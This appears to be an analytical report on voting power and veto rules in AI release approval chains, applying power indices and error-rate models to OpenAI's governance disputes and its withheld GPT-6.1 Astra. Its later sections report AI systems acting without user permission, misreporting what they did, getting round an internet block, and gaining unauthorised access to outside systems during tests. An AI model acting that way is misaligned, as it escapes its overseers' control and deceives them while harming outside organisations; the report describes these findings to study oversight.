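The shares are a bit misleading here, because the chief executive has a larger share in the chain than in a single majority vote but is decisive less often. The share rises only because everyone else loses even more. The last two columns are more informative, and show that all nine people, including the reviewers, gain power to prevent a release and lose power to initiate one.

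If the groups are equal in size, grouping gives nobody a larger share of the power. *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gelman, 2003) compares nine people voting together with the same nine in three groups of three. In the single vote, a person is decisive when the other eight split four to four, which has a probability of 0.273. In the grouped vote, a person is decisive only when the other two members of their group disagree and the other two groups also disagree. Each has a probability of 1/2, so everyone's probability of being decisive falls to 0.25.

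The loss occurs because a group casts all its votes for whichever side wins inside it. In Gelman's example, a 10–8 vote inside a group becomes 18–0 at the next level, so the eight who disagreed are counted with the majority. If everyone is equally likely to vote yes or no, no way of grouping equal voters gives them higher average power than a simple majority vote.

When groups are unequal, however, some voters can end up with more power than others. Randolph and colleagues cite John Banzhaf's analysis of the 1964 electoral college, in which a Californian had 3.312 times as much power as a voter in the District of Columbia. The Californian had less influence over the state's result than the District voter had over the District's, but California's many more electoral votes more than made up for it.

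#### Voting blocs

Voters can also form blocs. Suppose three members of a nine-person panel, perhaps all from the safety team, agree to vote among themselves first, then cast all three votes for whichever side wins. Each bloc member's vote is decisive if the other two disagree and the remaining six votes are close enough for the bloc to decide the result. Gelman calculates this probability as 1/2 × 50/64, or 0.391. For each of the six outsiders, the probability of being decisive falls from 0.273 to 0.156.

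A bloc of five harms the others even more. Its members have a power of 0.375 each and the other four have none, because five votes are always a majority. Three people can now force or block a release, because they decide how all five vote. If those three formed their own bloc within the five, two of them could decide the panel's vote, just as two directors can on the delegated committee.

If the six people left out of the first bloc of three form two blocs of their own, their power rises from 0.156 to 0.25. But the power of the first bloc's members falls from 0.391 to 0.25, and everyone has less power than before anyone formed a bloc. This is a prisoner's dilemma: each group gains by forming a bloc, but all of them lose when they all do it. Kikuchi and Koriyama (2022) find the same dilemma among groups with voting weights, such as the American states in a presidential election. Each group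 gains by casting its whole weight as a bloc, whatever the others do.

These gains depend on close votes. Wainer and Gelman, in *A Catch-22 in Assigning Primary Delegates*, use the nine voters to explain why an American state might give all its delegates to the winner of its primary election. They warn that a state where one candidate is almost certain to win may do better to divide its delegates. Similarly, a formal bloc would add little to the individual power of safety reviewers who nearly always agree, because a single member could rarely change the bloc's vote.

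#### Equal power and minority rule

Giving everyone equal power does not prevent a minority from deciding. Bartholdi and colleagues call a voting rule equitable if any voter could take any other's place, with the rest rearranged to match, without changing how the rule works. Three panels of three meet this test and give each reviewer a power of 0.25, but four reviewers can still outvote five.

Other equitable rules also let a minority decide. Suppose 25 reviewers each sit on one of five subject committees and one of five product committees, with one person for every combination. If a subject committee and a product committee are both unanimous, their choice wins. Otherwise the majority of all 25 decides. The two committees share one member, so nine people can decide the outcome, the same number as with five panels of five.

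Bartholdi and colleagues also prove that no equitable rule lets fewer than √*N* of *N* voters decide, so a decision by 25 reviewers needs at least five of them. A stricter test, which requires every pair of voters to be interchangeable with every other pair, rules out minority decisions for almost every number of voters. Panels fail this test because two reviewers on the same panel are not in the same position as two on different panels.

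### Whether nested votes make better decisions

The analysis so far has not considered whether the minority is right. If a model is too dangerous to release, a rule that lets four careful reviewers overrule five careless ones has worked as intended. *Condorcet's jury theorem* offers a way to study how often the majority is right. It assumes that one answer is correct and that each voter finds it independently with the same probability. If that probability is above one half, a majority vote becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows.

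Böttcher and Kernell (2021) prove in *Tradeoffs in Hierarchical Voting Systems* that under these conditions a single majority vote is always more accurate than a nested one with the same voters. If each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, the nested vote is always more accurate.

If nine reviewers are each right 70 per cent of the time, a majority vote among all nine is right 90.1 per cent of the time. If they are divided into three panels of three, and a majority of panels decides, the result is right only 88.0 per cent of the time. The two methods can differ only when the reviewers split five to four, and the four win in 27 of the 126 ways they can be spread across the panels. Since each reviewer is more likely to be right than wrong, the four are more often wrong than the five.

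The loss is greatest when there are as many groups as voters in each group. Böttcher and Kernell prove this for large numbers of voters and find the same pattern in calculations with smaller numbers. With 81 voters, a single vote of everyone needs 41 in favour. Three groups of 27 can approve with as few as 28, as can 27 groups of three. Nine groups of nine can approve with only 25, so a mistaken minority wins more often.

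Small panels may be worth using even if they make the vote about two percentage points less accurate. Three people can examine a cyber test in more detail than nine people who also have to read about biology, and a small gain in each reviewer's accuracy would offset the loss. For instance, if reviewers in panels were right 73 per cent of the time, the nested vote would be right 91.5 per cent of the time.

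#### When groups differ

A nested vote can also be better than a single vote when the groups with better judgement abstain more. It can correct for their absence because a group's decision counts the same however many of its members vote. If groups differ only in turnout, a single vote is still better.

Böttcher and Kernell's example has three groups, with three voters in each of the first two and five in the third. Members of the first two groups are right 90 per cent of the time, and members of the third only 10 per cent. The nested vote is right about 95 per cent of the time, because the two accurate groups outvote the inaccurate one. A single vote of all eleven is right only about 68 per cent of the time.

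This example is extreme, since a group that is wrong nine times in ten would do better to reverse its own decisions, but the problem it illustrates is more ordinary. The people who understand a dangerous capability best may be the busiest, and some may have to abstain because they built the model. If half of them miss a vote in which everyone votes together, less expert colleagues can outvote the rest. A separate panel protects the experts' influence, as long as enough of them still vote to reach a sound decision.

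#### Two kinds of mistake

Overall accuracy gives equal weight to releasing a dangerous model and refusing a safe one, but many people would rather risk refusing a safe one. Suppose each of the nine people in the example chain approves a safe model 70 per cent of the time and a dangerous one 30 per cent of the time, independently of the others.

| Rule | Dangerous models released | Safe models refused |
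|---|---|---|
| One majority vote of nine | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| Three panels of three, two must approve | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| The example chain | 1.1% | 54.1% |

The example chain releases far fewer dangerous models than either majority rule, but it refuses more than half of the safe ones. Böttcher and Kernell's theorem is a good reason to avoid splitting one majority vote into several, but not to abolish a chain in which every stage must approve, because such a chain is meant to refuse more safe models in order to release fewer dangerous ones.

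### When ties favour one side

Groups with an even number of members can tie, and the rule for ties can greatly change the outcome of a nested vote. *Sociophysics* (Galam, 2008) describes a model in which people form random groups of four and each group elects a representative. The representatives then form groups of four, and so on up to a single leader. A two–two tie goes to the side already in power.

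If a share *p* of the voters supports the challenger, a group elects the challenger's candidate with probability *p*⁴ + 4*p*³(1 − *p*), because at least three of its four members must agree. This probability equals *p* when *p* is about 77 per cent. With enough tiers, a challenger loses if their initial support is below that level and wins if it is above. For example, a challenger who starts with 69 per cent support gets 63 per cent of the representatives at the first tier, then 53, 36, 14 and 1 per cent at the next four.

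Galam also reports a simulation with 16,384 voters and eight levels, in which the challenger lost with 76.07 per cent support but won with 77.05 per cent. The threshold falls towards 50 per cent as even-sized groups get larger, because ties become rarer.

A release chain has fewer tiers than this, so the effect is weaker. With two tiers of four, a challenger with about 68 per cent support has an even chance of winning. Release panels are also small enough for people to choose their members deliberately, whereas the members of Galam's groups are chosen at random.

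For a release, the side in power is the one that wins ties. Suppose 16 reviewers sit in four panels of four, and ties count as refusals both within the panels and between them. Two reviewers can stop a panel and two panels can stop the release, so four people can block it. Forcing a release takes three reviewers in each of three panels, or nine people. If ties count as approvals instead, four people can release a model against the wishes of the other twelve, and blocking it takes nine.

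If the same reviewers vote on withdrawing a released model and a tie leaves it on the market, nine must agree to remove it, so four can block its removal.

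## Finding the vetoes that bind and the ways round them

The rules of an approval chain show who holds a veto. Whether that veto affects which models are released also depends on how cautious its holder is and whether anyone can get round it.

### Veto players

The political scientist George Tsebelis built a theory around veto holders' preferences in his 2002 book *Veto Players*. A veto player is a person or body that must agree before the status quo can change, and the status quo is whatever continues without agreement.

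Suppose the three stages of the example chain have to agree on the company's risk standard, the highest chance of a serious incident at which it will release a model. Each stage has a preferred figure:

reviewers' panel 3% – board committee 5% – chief executive 8%

The approvers at each stage also prefer a standard closer to their own figure. If the standard is now 4 per cent, the panel wants to lower it and the other two want to raise it, so it stays where it is. Any standard from 3 to 8 per cent would stay in place for the same reason. A standard of 10 per cent would be lowered, because all three would prefer 8.

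The stuck range widens as the veto players' preferred standards move further apart. If the chief executive wanted 4 per cent instead of 8, only standards from 3 to 5 per cent would be stuck.

With the original figures, the committee has a veto over the standard but adds no constraint. The midpoint between an old standard and a new one separates those who prefer the old one from those who prefer the new one. If the panel at 3 per cent and the chief executive at 8 are on the same side of that midpoint, the committee at 5 must be too, so it supports every change that the other two support. Tsebelis calls this absorption. The committee would add a constraint if its figure moved to 2 or 10 per cent, outside the range of the others.

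Absorption is rarer when approvers care about two issues, such as cyber risk and honesty. If two approvers already have vetoes, a third adds no constraint only if its preferred combination of the two issues lies on the straight line between theirs.

The outcome also depends on who makes the proposal. Starting from 10 per cent, the chief executive would accept any lower standard above 6 per cent, since 6 and 10 are equally far from the 8 per cent the chief executive prefers. If the chief executive makes a take-it-or-leave-it proposal, the standard becomes 8 per cent. If the reviewers make the proposal, they can bring it down to just over 6 per cent.

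### Who decides a release

If the three figures are limits, each stage approves any model whose risk is at or below its own. Because a release is a yes-or-no decision, the strictest stage then determines the outcome.

| Stage | Highest risk it accepts | Stage's Banzhaf power | Power to prevent | Models that only this stage refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' panel | 3% | 1/4 | 1 | above 3% and up to 5% |
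| Board committee | 5% | 1/4 | 1 | none |
| Chief executive | 8% | 1/4 | 1 | none |

If the panel's five reviewers accept risks of up to 1, 2, 3, 6 and 9 per cent, and approval needs three votes, the panel will approve a model only when its risk is 3 per cent or less. The middle reviewer therefore decides what the company releases. That reviewer has a Banzhaf power of 3/32, the lowest in the chain, while the chief executive has 1/4 but never changes the result. Raising the panel's quota to four votes would lower its limit, and the company's, to 2 per cent.

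The power indices don't capture this because they leave out preferences. The British monarch can veto any Act of Parliament but never does, and an index based on the rules would still count this as a full veto. But preferences can change when a new person takes over a post. If a new chief executive accepted only a 2 per cent risk, a veto that had never mattered would start to decide releases, even though the rules were the same.

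The result reverses if all three stages must agree to withdraw a model, because the most tolerant stage then decides. A released model that turns out to carry a 6 per cent risk stays on the market because the chief executive still finds that risk acceptable, even though the panel and the committee want the model withdrawn.

Tsebelis's approach requires knowing each approver's limits, which an analyst may not. Approvers seldom announce their limits and may not know them until a difficult model arrives. Some political scientists also dispute the theory's record, because countries whose governments need broad agreement have been more flexible than it predicts. The theory is safer to use for working out which approver would object first than for predicting how often a company will refuse to release a model.

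### How much power a veto should count for

Researchers have also asked how much weight a measure of voting power should give a veto, whoever holds it. Abizadeh and Vetta (2022), in *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power*, use the term YES-blocker for a voter who belongs to every winning group and so has an ordinary veto. A NO-blocker can pass a proposal by voting yes alone. The chief executive in the example chain is a YES-blocker. A chief executive who could also release a model alone would be both, and therefore a dictator.

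They propose five conditions, or postulates, for a reasonable measure. Two of them come in a strong and a weak version:

- Subadditivity: a bloc that includes a veto holder has no more power than its members had separately, added together. The weak version covers only blocs in which everyone has a veto.
- Minimum power: a veto holder has at least a dictator's power divided by the number of people in any winning group. The weak version covers only winning groups in which everyone has a veto.
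- Added blocker: if a new veto holder joins and nothing else changes, the other voters' powers stay in the same proportions. For a new YES-blocker, this applies to the power they have when voting yes.

The argument for subadditivity is that people who join a bloc give up the freedom to vote differently, and a bloc that can already veto everything gains no power to refuse. The argument for the minimum-power condition is that a winning group can act together as a dictator. Its other members cannot win without the veto holder, so the veto holder should have at least an average share of the group's power.

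Banzhaf power fails both versions of these two conditions. Three approvers who must all agree have 1/4 each, or 3/4 in total, but a bloc of all three would be a dictator with a power of 1. Each one's 1/4 is also below the required minimum of 1/3. With ten such approvers, each has 1/512 and the minimum is 1/10. In the example chain, the chief executive's 1/4 does meet the minimum, which is 1/6 because the smallest winning group has six people. Adding the US Commerce Department as a fourth stage lowers the chief executive's power to 1/8, below the new minimum of 1/7.

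The Shapley–Shubik index meets the minimum-power condition but fails the strong version of subadditivity and the added-blocker condition. The panel with a two-vote chair, two one-vote reviewers and a quota of 3 shows both failures. The chair's 2/3 and one reviewer's 1/6 add up to 5/6, but together they can decide everything. If a new veto holder joins the panel, the ratio of the chair's index to a reviewer's rises from 4 to 5, while the same ratio for Banzhaf power stays at 3.

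Abizadeh and Vetta's own Recursive Measure satisfies all five. A voter gets full credit when decisive and none when the outcome goes the other way. A voter who is on the winning side but not decisive gets partial credit, equal to the voter's average credit over the cases in which one fewer person votes with that side and the outcome stays the same.

For example, when a release needs three approvals and all three approvers refuse, none of them is decisive, because the other two refusals would still block it. Banzhaf power gives them no credit in this case, but the Recursive Measure gives each 1/3. Each approver's score averages 5/12 across all eight combinations of votes, which is above the minimum of 1/3. The three scores add up to 5/4, more than the bloc's power of 1.

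The postulates identify a real weakness in Banzhaf power, which shrinks as a chain gains stages even though each veto holder can still stop everything. But Coleman's power to prevent is 1 for a veto holder in a chain of any length, so an analyst can find the vetoes without a new measure. Switching to the Recursive Measure would also mean giving up at least one of Dubey, Einy and Haimanko's three axioms, since they proved that only Banzhaf power satisfies all three. None of these measures would distinguish a chief executive who refuses half of all models from one who has never refused any.

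### Tests of a binding veto

A veto binds if its holder would refuse some model that everyone else would release, and if that refusal would stop the release. In the example, only the panel's veto binds. If someone gets round the panel, the highest risk at which the company will release a model rises from 3 to 5 per cent, and if someone gets round the committee as well, it rises to 8 per cent. An absorbed veto is therefore still useful as a backup if someone gets round the binding one.

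#### Overruling or replacing the holder

The American president can veto legislation, but Congress can override the veto. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has less power, because it only advises. When OpenAI announced the group in December 2023, ETV Bharat reported that the group would send its reports to leadership and the board at the same time. That might have let directors object before a launch.

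A veto holder whom nobody can overrule may still be replaceable. OpenAI's directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who was on the board, described what followed in sworn testimony on 1 October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). He said executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that later that week the board agreed to resign and reinstate him. He also called the process leading to the removal rushed and the board inexperienced.

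The directors had the formal power to dismiss the chief executive and used it, but they could not make the decision last. A director who remembers that week might hesitate to reverse a release the chief executive wants.

#### Limiting the evidence

Approvers who receive thin or late evidence can still vote but may have no grounds for refusing. In 2024, some members of OpenAI's safety team felt pressure to rush tests of GPT-4 Omni to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders, according to three unnamed people cited in a report in the Sun Journal. OpenAI had invited employees to a party for the model before the testing began. Such pressure on the people who produce the evidence can weaken an approver's vote without removing it.

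#### Keeping the model out of review

The simplest way round a veto is to avoid asking its holder. A company can do this by calling a release a test, an update to an approved model, or internal use. Sometimes the label is accurate and the exemption is reasonable, because a small fix may not need a full review and reviewers can't evaluate a model unless someone is allowed to run it. The company is getting round the veto when it uses the label to exempt a model that the holder would have refused.

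Before anyone in the chain votes, someone has to decide whether a model falls under review at all. When security researchers raised concerns about GPT-4.1 in 2025, CyberScoop quoted two OpenAI statements about which models get attention. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reviews deployments with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold. In a 2023 post, the company said it would prioritise testing for models more powerful than the current industry frontier.

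The two statements can conflict. A model that is weaker than a competitor's best is not at the industry frontier, but it could reach a threshold for which its maker has no safeguards report. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group settles unclear cases, but only if somebody notices that a case is unclear and brings it to the group.

### The Deployment Safety Board

Several disputes about avoided reviews have centred on the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), a joint body of Microsoft and OpenAI. According to Microsoft, the two companies set up the board's processes in 2021 and agreed on capability thresholds that trigger a review before a model's first release or "downstream deployment". They used the process for several frontier models, including GPT-4.

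#### The trial in India

Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the DSB's approval, and Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, published by DeepLearning.AI.

Microsoft described its Indian trials differently in February 2023, while its new Bing chatbot was attracting attention for disturbing conversations. It said it had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020, as quoted in Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney*. Both accounts could be true, because Microsoft could have started the trial in late 2020, before the DSB's processes existed, and added GPT-4 later. Microsoft did not say in this statement whether anyone had approved GPT-4 for use in India.

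If the DeepLearning.AI account is right, the trial probably avoided review because it was a test. Companies may use a trial in one country to learn about a model before launching it, but the people using it in India already have the model. Microsoft's phrase "downstream deployment" seems to cover a product trial with real users.

#### The three enhancements

According to the same account, Altman told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one of them.

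On this account, the DSB may have done its job by withholding approval from two of the three. The weakness was in how the directors learned of its decisions. If they relied on the chief executive to report them, they could not tell when he was wrong, whether by mistake or on purpose. A board that can reverse decisions needs the reviewers to report to it directly.

#### GPT-4 Turbo

The best evidence comes from the sworn testimony of two former senior figures in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said in a deposition that Altman had once incorrectly told her that the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board (Futurism, *Under Oath*).

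The model was probably GPT-4 Turbo. In 2023, Sutskever sent the independent directors a 52-page memo about Altman, with a section headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB", referring to Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI executive. Sutskever did not send the memo to Altman because he feared Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear".

Questioned by OpenAI's lawyer, Sutskever said that all the screenshots in that section came from Murati and that he had not spoken to Kwon about the matter. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB. He had once thought he knew whether Altman supported a review, but in hindsight realised he had only "secondhand knowledge". He said he had since learned no facts that changed his view.

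Judging by that questioning, OpenAI's answer seems to be that the memo's claim depended on one person's word. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers used testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility. Altman testified that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI and control it. That motive may help explain the lawsuit, but it has no bearing on what Altman told Murati.

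Murati witnessed that conversation and Sutskever did not, so the two accounts should not count as independent confirmation. Neither account shows whether the model skipped the review. But a claim that the lawyers had cleared a model to bypass the DSB would make little sense unless people at OpenAI thought lawyers could do that. Anyone with that power belongs on the list of approvers, and in practice so does anyone who reports the lawyers' answer to the people waiting for it.

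### The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not go ahead with its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reporter.gr, a Greek news site summarising a Wall Street Journal report, the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing demanding tasks without help. But it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests, which measure how far a model does what people want.

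Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports the safety team's findings that the model sometimes carried on with a task without asking the user's permission, that it relied on external tools when that was unsafe, and that it did not always accurately disclose what it had or had not done. An agent that exceeds its permissions and then misreports its actions is harder to supervise than one with either fault alone.

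Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain describes a trade-off between keeping a model within its permitted scope and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models.

#### Who decided

Jain explained the decision, and OpenAI's researchers had voiced the concerns behind it, according to Beaumont, in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*. Neither fact identifies the person who decided. CBS News and Reporter.gr attribute the decision only to the company. Under OpenAI's published rules, it would have belonged to the chief executive or someone the chief executive had designated, possibly Jain. To identify the veto holder, an analyst would still need to know:

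- whether the Safety Advisory Group reviewed the model and what it recommended;
- whether Altman made the decision himself;
- whether the directors knew about it beforehand, and whether any of them objected;
- what result would have met "the bar", and who had set it;
- whether the same people could approve the model later without another review.

The bar is especially hard to identify because the Preparedness Framework's thresholds concern dangerous capabilities, while the reported problems concern permission and honesty. Those problems could affect a judgement about whether the safeguards were good enough, or OpenAI may have applied a separate internal standard.

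It is also unclear whether the decision is final. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* treats it as a cancellation, Beaumont calls it a delay, and Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, expected delays. If it is only a delay, someone still has to decide whether to release the model.

#### Whether the safety team had a veto

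The safety team found problems and the release did not happen. A binding veto would produce that result, but so would a chief executive who read the results and agreed. Altman had already endorsed calls for the industry to slow down, and OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before. OpenAI had also just added two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, so it still had something new to offer customers.

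OpenAI announced the decision the day before its annual developer conference, where it has often presented new products. The inconvenient timing suggests that the people in charge took the test results seriously, but it doesn't show whether the chief executive could not overrule the safety team or chose not to. A case in which the safety team objected and the chief executive wanted to go ahead would be much better evidence.

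Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for its "seemingly unilateral" decision to scrap the model but argues that a private company should not be responsible for making it. His objection holds even if OpenAI was right this time, since the same people could have approved the model. However, the evidence against GPT-6.1 Astra came from inside OpenAI, so an outside body making the decision would still depend on the company unless it could run its own tests.

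### Internal deployment

A company that withholds a model from the public may still let employees use it to write code and AI agents run it for hours on research tasks. According to Israel National News, Jain said OpenAI wants to develop models safely whether they stay inside the company or reach users, but that "we have an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. This suggests that a model could fall short of the bar for release and still be good enough for internal use.

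No government listed earlier requires companies to get its consent before their employees use a new model. Export controls are a partial exception, since the order against Fable 5 also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, but Commerce could restrict an internal model only if it knew the model existed.

Under OpenAI's rules, some internal agentic systems go to the Safety Advisory Group. But someone has to judge whether a system extends the capability frontier substantially enough to qualify, and an incremental version of an existing model may not.

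Companies have good reasons to make internal use easier than a public release. Reviewers have to run a model to test it, and a company can cut off its own staff faster than millions of customers. But an internal model may have fewer safeguards and more access to the company's code and computers, and keeping it inside does not always protect outsiders. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were in testing, and CBS News reports that Anthropic's Claude also gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during tests.

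On 20 September, an agent that OpenAI was training (not GPT-6.1 Astra) got round a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but training continued for about another two and a half hours. These incidents happened in tests and training rather than everyday internal use, but in each case a model reached systems outside the company before anyone had approved it for release.

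Suppose the chief executive in the example chain can authorise internal use without anyone else's approval. The chief executive's Banzhaf power is then 1 for that decision, compared with 1/4 for a public release, and the highest acceptable risk rises from 3 to 8 per cent. A model with a 6 per cent risk, which both the reviewers and the directors would refuse, could run inside the company for as long as the chief executive allowed.

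Like a public release, internal use changes the status quo, because once staff depend on the model, somebody has to decide to stop using it. OpenAI made such a decision after the September incident, when it halted training, evaluations and the use of tools by its most capable models. It decided on that pause itself, and it will also decide when the added safeguards are good enough to resume.

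## Checking whether the approvers judge independently

An extra approval adds protection only if the approver would sometimes catch a mistake that the others missed. If three bodies with veto power all read the same misleading test report, they may all approve the same dangerous model. The accuracy figures so far, including those from Böttcher and Kernell's comparison of single and nested votes, are based on the assumption that approvers make mistakes independently.

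### Error rates by approval rule

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) studied how an organisation's structure combines its members' mistakes, both refusing good projects and accepting bad ones. They compared a hierarchy, where a project goes ahead only if every level approves it, with a polyarchy, where any of several people can start a project even if another has refused it. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), they extended the comparison to committees that can require any number of approvals, from one to all.

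Suppose each of three bodies approves 90 per cent of safe models and 20 per cent of unsafe ones, independently of the others.

- If all three must approve, 0.9³ = 72.9 per cent of safe models pass and 0.2³ = 0.8 per cent of unsafe ones.
- If two of three are enough, the models that exactly two bodies approve pass as well. That adds 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 24.3 per cent of safe models and 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 9.6 per cent of unsafe ones, for totals of 97.2 and 10.4 per cent.
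- If any one is enough, a model fails only when all three refuse it, so 1 − 0.1³ = 99.9 per cent of safe models pass and 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8 per cent of unsafe ones.

The best rule depends on how common unsafe models are and how much harm they do. If one model in ten is unsafe, requiring three approvals instead of two blocks about 10 more unsafe models and about 219 more safe ones for every 1,000 considered. The stricter rule is worthwhile if one unsafe release does more harm than about 23 safe releases do good. That is plausible for a model that could help someone attack a power grid, but not for one whose worst fault is giving bad recipe advice.

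*The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, a later note on hierarchies and polyarchies, found that either extreme is usually suboptimal for an organisation. A company therefore needs a reason to require every approval, and the obvious one is that one of the two mistakes does much more harm than the other.

### When the bodies share one judgement

Now suppose the three bodies share a single judgement on half of all models, perhaps because they rely on the same test report, and judge the other half independently. When they share a judgement, all three vote the same way, so the rule makes no difference: 90 per cent of safe models and 20 per cent of unsafe ones pass. The overall result is the average of these figures and the independent ones. For the all-must-approve rule:

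- unsafe models passed = ½ × 20% + ½ × 0.8% = 10.4%;
- safe models passed = ½ × 90% + ½ × 72.9% = 81.45%, so the company holds back about 18.6%.

| Approvals needed | Unsafe passed, independent | Unsafe passed, half shared | Safe held back, independent | Safe held back, half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all three | 0.8% | 10.4% | 27.1% | 18.6% |
| two of three | 10.4% | 15.2% | 2.8% | 6.4% |
| any one | 48.8% | 34.4% | 0.1% | 5.1% |

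The all-must-approve rule now passes 13 times as many unsafe models as before. It passes as many unsafe models as an independent two-of-three vote would, but holds back more than six times as many safe ones. The company may not notice, because the easiest change to see is that more safe models are getting through.

The third approval adds very little here. If the bodies judged independently, the third would stop 80 per cent of the unsafe models that the first two passed. With judgements half shared, it stops only about 13 per cent of them. The first two pass 12 per cent of all unsafe models, and all three pass 10.4 per cent.

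Adding more bodies of the same kind doesn't help either. With ten of them, 10 per cent of unsafe models would still pass, because all ten make the same mistake whenever they share a judgement. The share of safe models that pass would drop from 81 to 62 per cent.

The approvers may also share mistakes about unsafe models but not about safe ones, for example if they all rely on a test that misses a dangerous capability. The company would then pass 10.4 per cent of unsafe models and still hold back 27.1 per cent of safe ones.

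### Followers and overlapping members

Dependence also changes who holds power. When all five reviewers in the example chain vote independently, each has a power of 0.375 within the panel. Suppose instead that one of them always votes the same way as a senior colleague, who then controls two votes while the other three reviewers have one each. The colleague decides the panel's vote whenever one or two of those three say yes, which happens in 6 of the 8 ways they can vote, so the colleague's power rises to 0.75. Each of the three is decisive only when the other two both vote against the pair, which happens in 2 cases of 8, so each one's power falls to 0.25.

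In the whole chain, the leader's Banzhaf power is now 3/16, more than a director's 1/8. The chief executive's power stays at 1/4 because the panel still approves half the time. If a second reviewer started following the same leader, the leader would control three votes, enough to decide the panel's outcome alone.

If only one reviewer understands cyber attacks, the others may be right to defer to that reviewer on that subject, and they might not defer at all on biological risk. An analyst should therefore check each subject separately for reviewers who follow others.

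Approvers at one stage can also follow someone at another. If two of the three directors always vote with the chief executive, the third director becomes a dummy and the board committee never refuses a model that the chief executive has approved. The chief executive's power rises from 1/4 to 1/2. The company still requires three approvals, but they reflect only two judgements, the panel's and the chief executive's.

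#### When the chief executive joins the committee

A person who sits at two stages has a similar effect. Suppose the chief executive must consent at the second stage and also holds one of the three seats on the board committee. Any model that passes the second stage then already has one yes vote on the committee and needs only one more.

The chief executive is now decisive when the panel approves (probability 1/2) and at least one of the two remaining directors approves (3/4), so the chief executive's power is 3/8. For each way the panel can approve, three combinations of the two directors' votes win (either one alone, or both). Each director is decisive in only one of the three, so each director's power to prevent is 1/3.

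| Approver | Banzhaf power before | Banzhaf power after | Power to prevent before | Power to prevent after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 1/4 | 3/8 | 1 | 1 |
| Each remaining director | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Each reviewer | 3/32 | 9/64 | 3/8 | 3/8 |

A director's Banzhaf power stays at 1/8, so that column alone doesn't show the change. Before the change, any two of the three directors could block a release. Two directors can still block one, but they now have to be the two who are not the chief executive.

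The effect on errors is larger. Suppose the chief executive and each director independently approve 20 per cent of unsafe models. A committee of three separate directors would stop about 90 per cent of the unsafe models that the chief executive had approved. If the chief executive were one of the three, the committee would stop 64 per cent, because the other two members would both have to refuse.

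When stages share a member, the analyst has to work out the result once with that member voting yes and once with that member voting no, then combine the two results instead of simply multiplying the stages' powers.

### Models of correlated voting

Approvers often lean the same way without copying anyone. Kirsch (2017) describes this with the common belief model in *Effectiveness, Decisiveness and Success in Weighted Voting Systems*. Before each vote, a random number *p* between 0 and 1 is drawn, which can stand for how favourable the general mood is towards the AI model. Each voter then votes yes with probability *p*, independently of the others. The more *p* varies from one vote to the next, the more the voters agree.

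Two established measures are special cases. A voter's chance of being decisive is its Banzhaf power if *p* is always 1/2, and its Shapley–Shubik index if *p* is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. If *p* is either 0 or 1, with equal chance, all voters always agree.

When all three bodies must approve, each is decisive when the other two say yes, so its power is the average of *p*². When two approvals out of three are enough, each is decisive when the other two disagree, so its power is the average of 2*p*(1 − *p*).

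| Mood, *p* | Power if all three must approve | Power if two of three are enough | Chance of release if all must approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| always 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| any value equally likely | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 0 or 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

Stronger agreement among the approvers gives a veto holder more power, because the other approvals are more often in place, and gives a member of a majority less. But in the last row, the veto holder could change the outcome half the time and never refuses a model that the others approve, so the veto has no effect on which models are released.

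Kirsch also shows that being on the winning side is poor evidence of power when votes are correlated. Under the coin-toss assumption, each of five reviewers is on the winning side 69 per cent of the time and decisive 37.5 per cent of the time. If *p* is equally likely to take any value, each is on the winning side 80 per cent of the time but decisive only 20 per cent of the time. A safety reviewer whose view nearly always prevails may therefore have great influence, or may just usually agree with the other reviewers.

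The common belief model treats all voters as interchangeable, so it can't represent a particular pair who vote together. Guillermo Owen's 1977 variant of the Shapley–Shubik index can represent such a pair, because it counts only the joining orders in which the members of a bloc arrive consecutively. With two allies among five reviewers, there are four units to order, the pair and three individuals. The pair is pivotal when it comes second or third, so it has an index of 1/2, or 1/4 for each ally. The other three reviewers have 1/6 each. Without the alliance, everyone would have 1/5.

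Owen later treated Banzhaf power in the same way. Each ally then keeps 0.375, and the other three fall to 0.25 each. The allies' combined power is 0.75, the same as the leader's in the earlier case, but they split it equally because neither has given up an independent vote.

If each stage of the example chain counts as a bloc, Owen's 1977 index gives exactly the figures that composition requires. But Owen's method takes the blocs as an input, and two reviewers who agree three times in four are neither a bloc nor independent.

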